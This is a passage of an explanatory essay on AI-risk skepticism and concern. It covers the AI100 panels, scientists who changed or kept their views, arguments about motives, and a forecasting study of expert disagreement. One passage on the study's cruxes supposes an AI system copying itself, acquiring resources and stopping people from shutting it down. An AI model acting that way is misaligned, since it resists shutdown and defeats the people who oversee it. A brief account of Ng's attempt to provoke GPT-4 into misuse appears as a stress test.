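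Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the 12-person panel of 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's main conclusions, including that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention and that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) covers both the report and the July break-in at Hugging Face, an obvious example of such a risk.

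The 2016 panel worried about clumsy regulation, while the 2026 panel worries that countries cannot agree on any rules, and calls AI governance fragmented and increasingly a matter of national security. *“L’intelligenza artificiale corre più veloce dei governi”, l’allarme di Stanford*, an article on the Italian politician's blog beppegrillo.it, adds that the 2026 panel sees a need for new international rules on weapons whose software picks targets without a person directly involved. Such rules are compatible with the 2016 argument because they cover one use of AI. Infobae reports that the 2026 panel also asks societies to treat the direction of AI as a collective decision, which is harder to reconcile with the 2016 warning against regulating AI in general.

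The 2026 panel raised doubts about AI's progress and economic benefits, most of which Narayanan and Kapoor could share, rather than simply adopting the safety proponents' view. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that the panel thinks developers are running short of new high-quality data and that computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel also found no sign of AI's benefits in national economic statistics or company returns.

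The change in wording shows how far a group of established experts could move from what an earlier group had considered sensible ten years before. Different people wrote the reports, so the change doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Peter Stone, who led the 2016 panel, said in Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* that the reports were unusual because "AI insiders" wrote them. In a November 2026 talk described in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge asked why those insiders had underestimated what larger models would achieve.

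### People who changed their minds

In 2015, people who agreed with Andrew Ng could cite Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who had helped develop deep learning. Early that year Bengio told *Popular Science* that journalists were spreading fear of AI out of all proportion to reality, and that even a machine with the intelligence of a mouse was far off.

ChatGPT changed Yoshua Bengio's view. In 2023 he wrote that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and that he was now 90 per cent confident it would take between 5 and 20 years. He signed the letter asking for a pause. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design AI that can explain and predict things without having goals of its own.

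Bengio also tried to explain why he had not worried earlier. He had read some of the arguments, including Russell's, but found it more comfortable to think about the good his research would do. This is some of the best evidence that wishful thinking contributed to skepticism, because he was describing himself. Still, people often misremember why they believed something, and improvements in AI systems gave Bengio an ordinary reason to revise his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

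Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, changed his mind mainly about timing. He was already pessimistic about the outcome in 2015, when he told Nick Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he no longer believed AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. One reason was that large language models seemed to know far more than any person, although they had perhaps a trillion connections and a brain has about 100 trillion. The other was that identical copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it by copying the changes in their connections. People have to explain what they have learned in words, which is much slower. In December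 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

LessWrong used Douglas Hofstadter as its example of someone who expected human-level AI to take centuries, but he also changed his mind in 2023. He said in an interview that his beliefs about AI were collapsing, that AI might soon eclipse humanity, and that he thought about this every day.

Together, these changes of mind are weaker evidence than they seem, because the three men were reacting to the same few systems at about the same time. Newspapers are also more likely to report that a famous scientist has changed their mind than that they still hold the same opinion. But the changes show that skeptics could treat the claim that human-level AI is far off as a prediction and give it up when events went against it.

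### People who did not

Ng has kept his view and tried to test it. In December 2023 he reported in his newsletter, The Batch, that he had tried and failed to make GPT-4 kill everyone. He gave it a pretend command it could use to start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminded it that people cause them. GPT-4 never used the command. The experiment is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 would not fall into such an obvious trap, but Russell and Bengio worry about more capable systems in situations that developers did not think to test.

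In January 2026 Ng proposed a test for AGI. A judge would give the system a computer with internet access and video calls, then set it work over several days, such as training for a call-centre job and then doing it. The system would pass if it did the work as well as a skilled person. The test sets a clear point at which Ng would have to drop his skepticism. In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, he believed that fear of extinction had faded.

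Brooks still thinks that people greatly overestimate AI. In 2024 he told TechCrunch that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it has the other abilities that a person who did it would have. This assumption does cause errors. GPT-4, for example, did better on the bar exam than it does at a lawyer's work. In a September 2025 essay he argued that training humanoid robots on video would not teach them to use their hands well, because video doesn't record touch and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. His yearly scorecards cover robots and language models in more detail than superintelligence.

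Etzioni, whose poll of AAAI Fellows had provoked Russell in 2016, did more than most skeptics to say what would worry him. In a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, he named "canaries", developments that would warn people that human-level AI was getting closer:

- AI that can work out for itself what learning problem to solve, with people no longer choosing the goal and preparing the data
- fully self-driving cars
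- AI doctors able to handle a wide range of medical work

Etzioni thought these warning signs would give people plenty of time to react. By his standard, they have begun to appear, but none is complete. By 2026 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities, though not everywhere a human driver could go. AI agents could devise training methods, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment people still chose the goals and wrote the tests. No AI system does all of a doctor's work. In June 2023 Etzioni was still scornful of talk about existential risk, telling the *New York Times* that "hypothetical" was "such a polite way of phrasing" what he thought of it.

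### How safety proponents explain skepticism

Russell suspected that denial and tribalism lay behind the 2016 panel's sentence about superhuman robots. Denying that human-level AI was possible would spare AI researchers from asking where their work was leading, and tribalism would make them instinctively defend the field against an apparent attack. Bengio's account of himself supports the denial explanation, at least in his own case. But Russell had no direct evidence of what the 17 panel members were thinking, and Brooks had published his technical reasons two years earlier.

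Roman Yampolskiy looked more systematically for the causes of skepticism in his 2021 survey of it. One cause he gives is conflict of interest, since AI researchers' salaries, grants and reputations depend on their field. Another is that many experts in building AI have never studied the research on its safety. He also blames ordinary biases, such as reluctance to accept ideas that sound absurd or are unpleasant to think about, and compares this skepticism with skepticism about other scientific findings.

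The longer survey he co-wrote in 2023 sorts objections by the type of mistaken thinking involved. This assumes that the objections are mistakes, which is the point in dispute. The parallels with other sciences have a similar problem. People who deny that the climate is warming reject a large body of measurements, but skeptics had no comparable body of measurements about superintelligence to reject.

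The causes he gives also apply to safety proponents. Safety researchers' salaries depend on people taking the danger seriously, and most of them are not experts in everything that might prevent a catastrophe. Infobae cites a Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Even a difference this clear is hard to interpret, because self-interest would make experts more optimistic, but so might knowing more about AI.

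In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who runs a small institute that studies global catastrophes, concluded that most skepticism up to then appeared to be honest intellectual debate. But he worried that AI companies might come to have a profit motive for encouraging it. Tobacco companies had spent decades encouraging doubt about whether smoking caused cancer, and they didn't have to win the argument, because doubt was enough to delay regulation. Baum thought the tactic would work well for AI companies too, because the subject is so uncertain and there were already plenty of sincere skeptics to quote.

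Baum was right that companies would spend heavily to influence regulation. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. (Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.)

But AI companies have made little use of the claim that human-level AI is far off, though it would help them most if they were following the tobacco industry's example. Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs, and OpenAI has set a target date for an automated AI researcher. Investors pay for the prospect of very capable AI, so a company that publicly called it centuries away would give them a reason to value the company less. Lobbyists have more often argued that rules would hold back innovation or help China.

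### How skeptics explain the worry

Skeptics have made two main accusations, that warnings about AI advertise it and that they help large companies get laws that hurt small ones.

The charge that AI companies' warnings serve as advertising is plausible because a warning and an advertisement can both rely on the claim that a system is extraordinarily capable. OpenAI got enormous publicity in 2019 by withholding the full version of GPT-2, which looks harmless today. Anthropic's warnings did not prevent its record share sale.

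Commercial motives cannot explain where the worry came from. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. Neither was selling AI products. More recently, Ng said that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Hinton offered himself as a counterexample in October 2023, saying he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show what motivated the people who stayed.

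Ng's remark was a version of the second accusation, which Marc Andreessen also made in his June 2023 essay, using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. When American towns banned Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen compared sincere believers in AI safety to the Baptists and company executives to the bootleggers.

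The economic reasoning is sound. Suppose every AI developer had to pay $5 million a year for audits. That is 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion a year, but half for one that earns $10 million. A large company might reasonably accept the cost in order to burden its smaller competitors.

Some evidence fits the accusation that AI companies want rules mainly to hold back competitors. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured licences for the most capable models. The following month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law that would have applied to its own products. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047, which covered only very expensive models and so would not have helped it hold back competitors. This opposition doesn't count against the accusation, although plenty of companies dislike expensive rules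 for simpler reasons.

Anthropic's behaviour is harder to explain this way. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, whose main requirements exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Such a law puts the cost on Anthropic and its largest competitors. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, the company has also taken some steps towards Amodei's legislative proposals without waiting for a law. Rules that slow every leading company could still protect whichever one is ahead, so critics have a reason to check the details of the rules.

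Skeptics also point to philanthropic funding. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay the salaries of advisers on AI in congressional offices. The report raised a fair question about influence, since Moskovitz had also invested in the AI company Anthropic. But the funding doesn't make the risk from AI any less real, just as foundation money for malaria research doesn't make malaria less dangerous.

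### What a motive can show

If someone has an interest in making a claim, their word is worth less as evidence for it, but the interest is not evidence that the claim is false. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after hearing it = odds before × Pr(they say it if true) / Pr(they say it if false)

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. An independent tester then raises the alarm. The tester would do this 80 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it were safe, so the odds rise to 4 to 9, or a chance of about 31 per cent. If the alarm comes instead from a company that would issue the same warning 90 per cent of the time in either case, your estimate stays at 10 per cent. The company's warning would lower your estimate only if the company were more likely to warn about safe models than dangerous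 ones.

The same rule applies to a skeptic whose grant depends on public enthusiasm for AI. If both sides have strong enough interests, it is sensible to ignore who is speaking and look at evidence that others can check. Russell's argument about the off switch and Brooks's observations about robot hands would be just as good whoever had paid for them.

Motives matter more when nobody else can check the facts. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for why it delayed a training run, so its reasons for wanting to look careful are relevant. But they can judge whether a goal can be badly specified without trusting Anthropic.

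### Forecasters who argued for two months

If self-interest or ignorance explained most of the disagreement, people with no product to sell should have moved closer together after a long exchange of arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such an exchange in April and May 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In its tournament the year before, subject experts and general forecasters had differed widely on the main threats to humanity, and the institute designed the new study to find out why they disagreed about AI.

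The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 participants, half "concerned" and half "skeptical". The concerned participants were all experts in AI or related subjects, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters. They read background material, wrote out their arguments, questioned one another and revised their forecasts. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

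| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups were still far apart after two months of argument. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded, in an article excerpted by Ethical Psychology, that the disagreement could not come from a lack of information or exposure to other views, since the participants had received a great deal of both. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

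The groups came much closer on the last question, which 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called one of the study's most striking results. "Severe harm" was a broader category than existential catastrophe, covering extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. But the skeptics also seem to have expected the danger to come later. A constant risk of 0.12 per cent every 77 years would add up to only about 1.5 per cent over 1,000 years, a twentieth of their forecast. Many of them were therefore close to Tegmark's techno-skeptics.

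The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and stop people from shutting it down. The institute expected even one of the top cruxes to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

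Consistency limits how far a single event can move a skeptic. If *X* is a catastrophe and *C* is a warning sign, then

Pr(*X* if *C* happens) ≤ Pr(*X*) / Pr(*C*)

A skeptic who puts *X* at 0.12 per cent and *C* at 10 per cent can raise their estimate of *X* to at most 1.2 per cent after seeing *C*. *C* alone could raise it to the concerned group's 20 per cent only if the skeptic had nearly ruled *C* out beforehand, putting it at 0.6 per cent or less.

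In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason for them to be less sure that AI will develop slowly, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction.

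The participants in the 2023 study mostly agreed about the next few years but differed about the longer term and about how the world usually works. Skeptics tended to think that large changes come slowly, that people respond to problems as they appear, and that killing everyone is extremely hard. They considered a forecast of extinction an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Concerned participants thought it more extraordinary to suppose that people could create something much more intelligent than themselves and stay in control of it. Honest people can start from either assumption, and neither group found a decisive reason to abandon its own during two months of discussion.

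The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. The concerned group also included people who worked on AI risk for a living, so the study did not completely remove self-interest as a factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer survey with answers from May and June 2026, separates some of the possible reasons for disagreement by having forecasters estimate many of the risks under specific scenarios of AI progress. A skeptic who expects AI to develop slowly should give a much higher risk in the fast scenario, while one who thinks advanced AI would be easy to control should give a low risk in every scenario.
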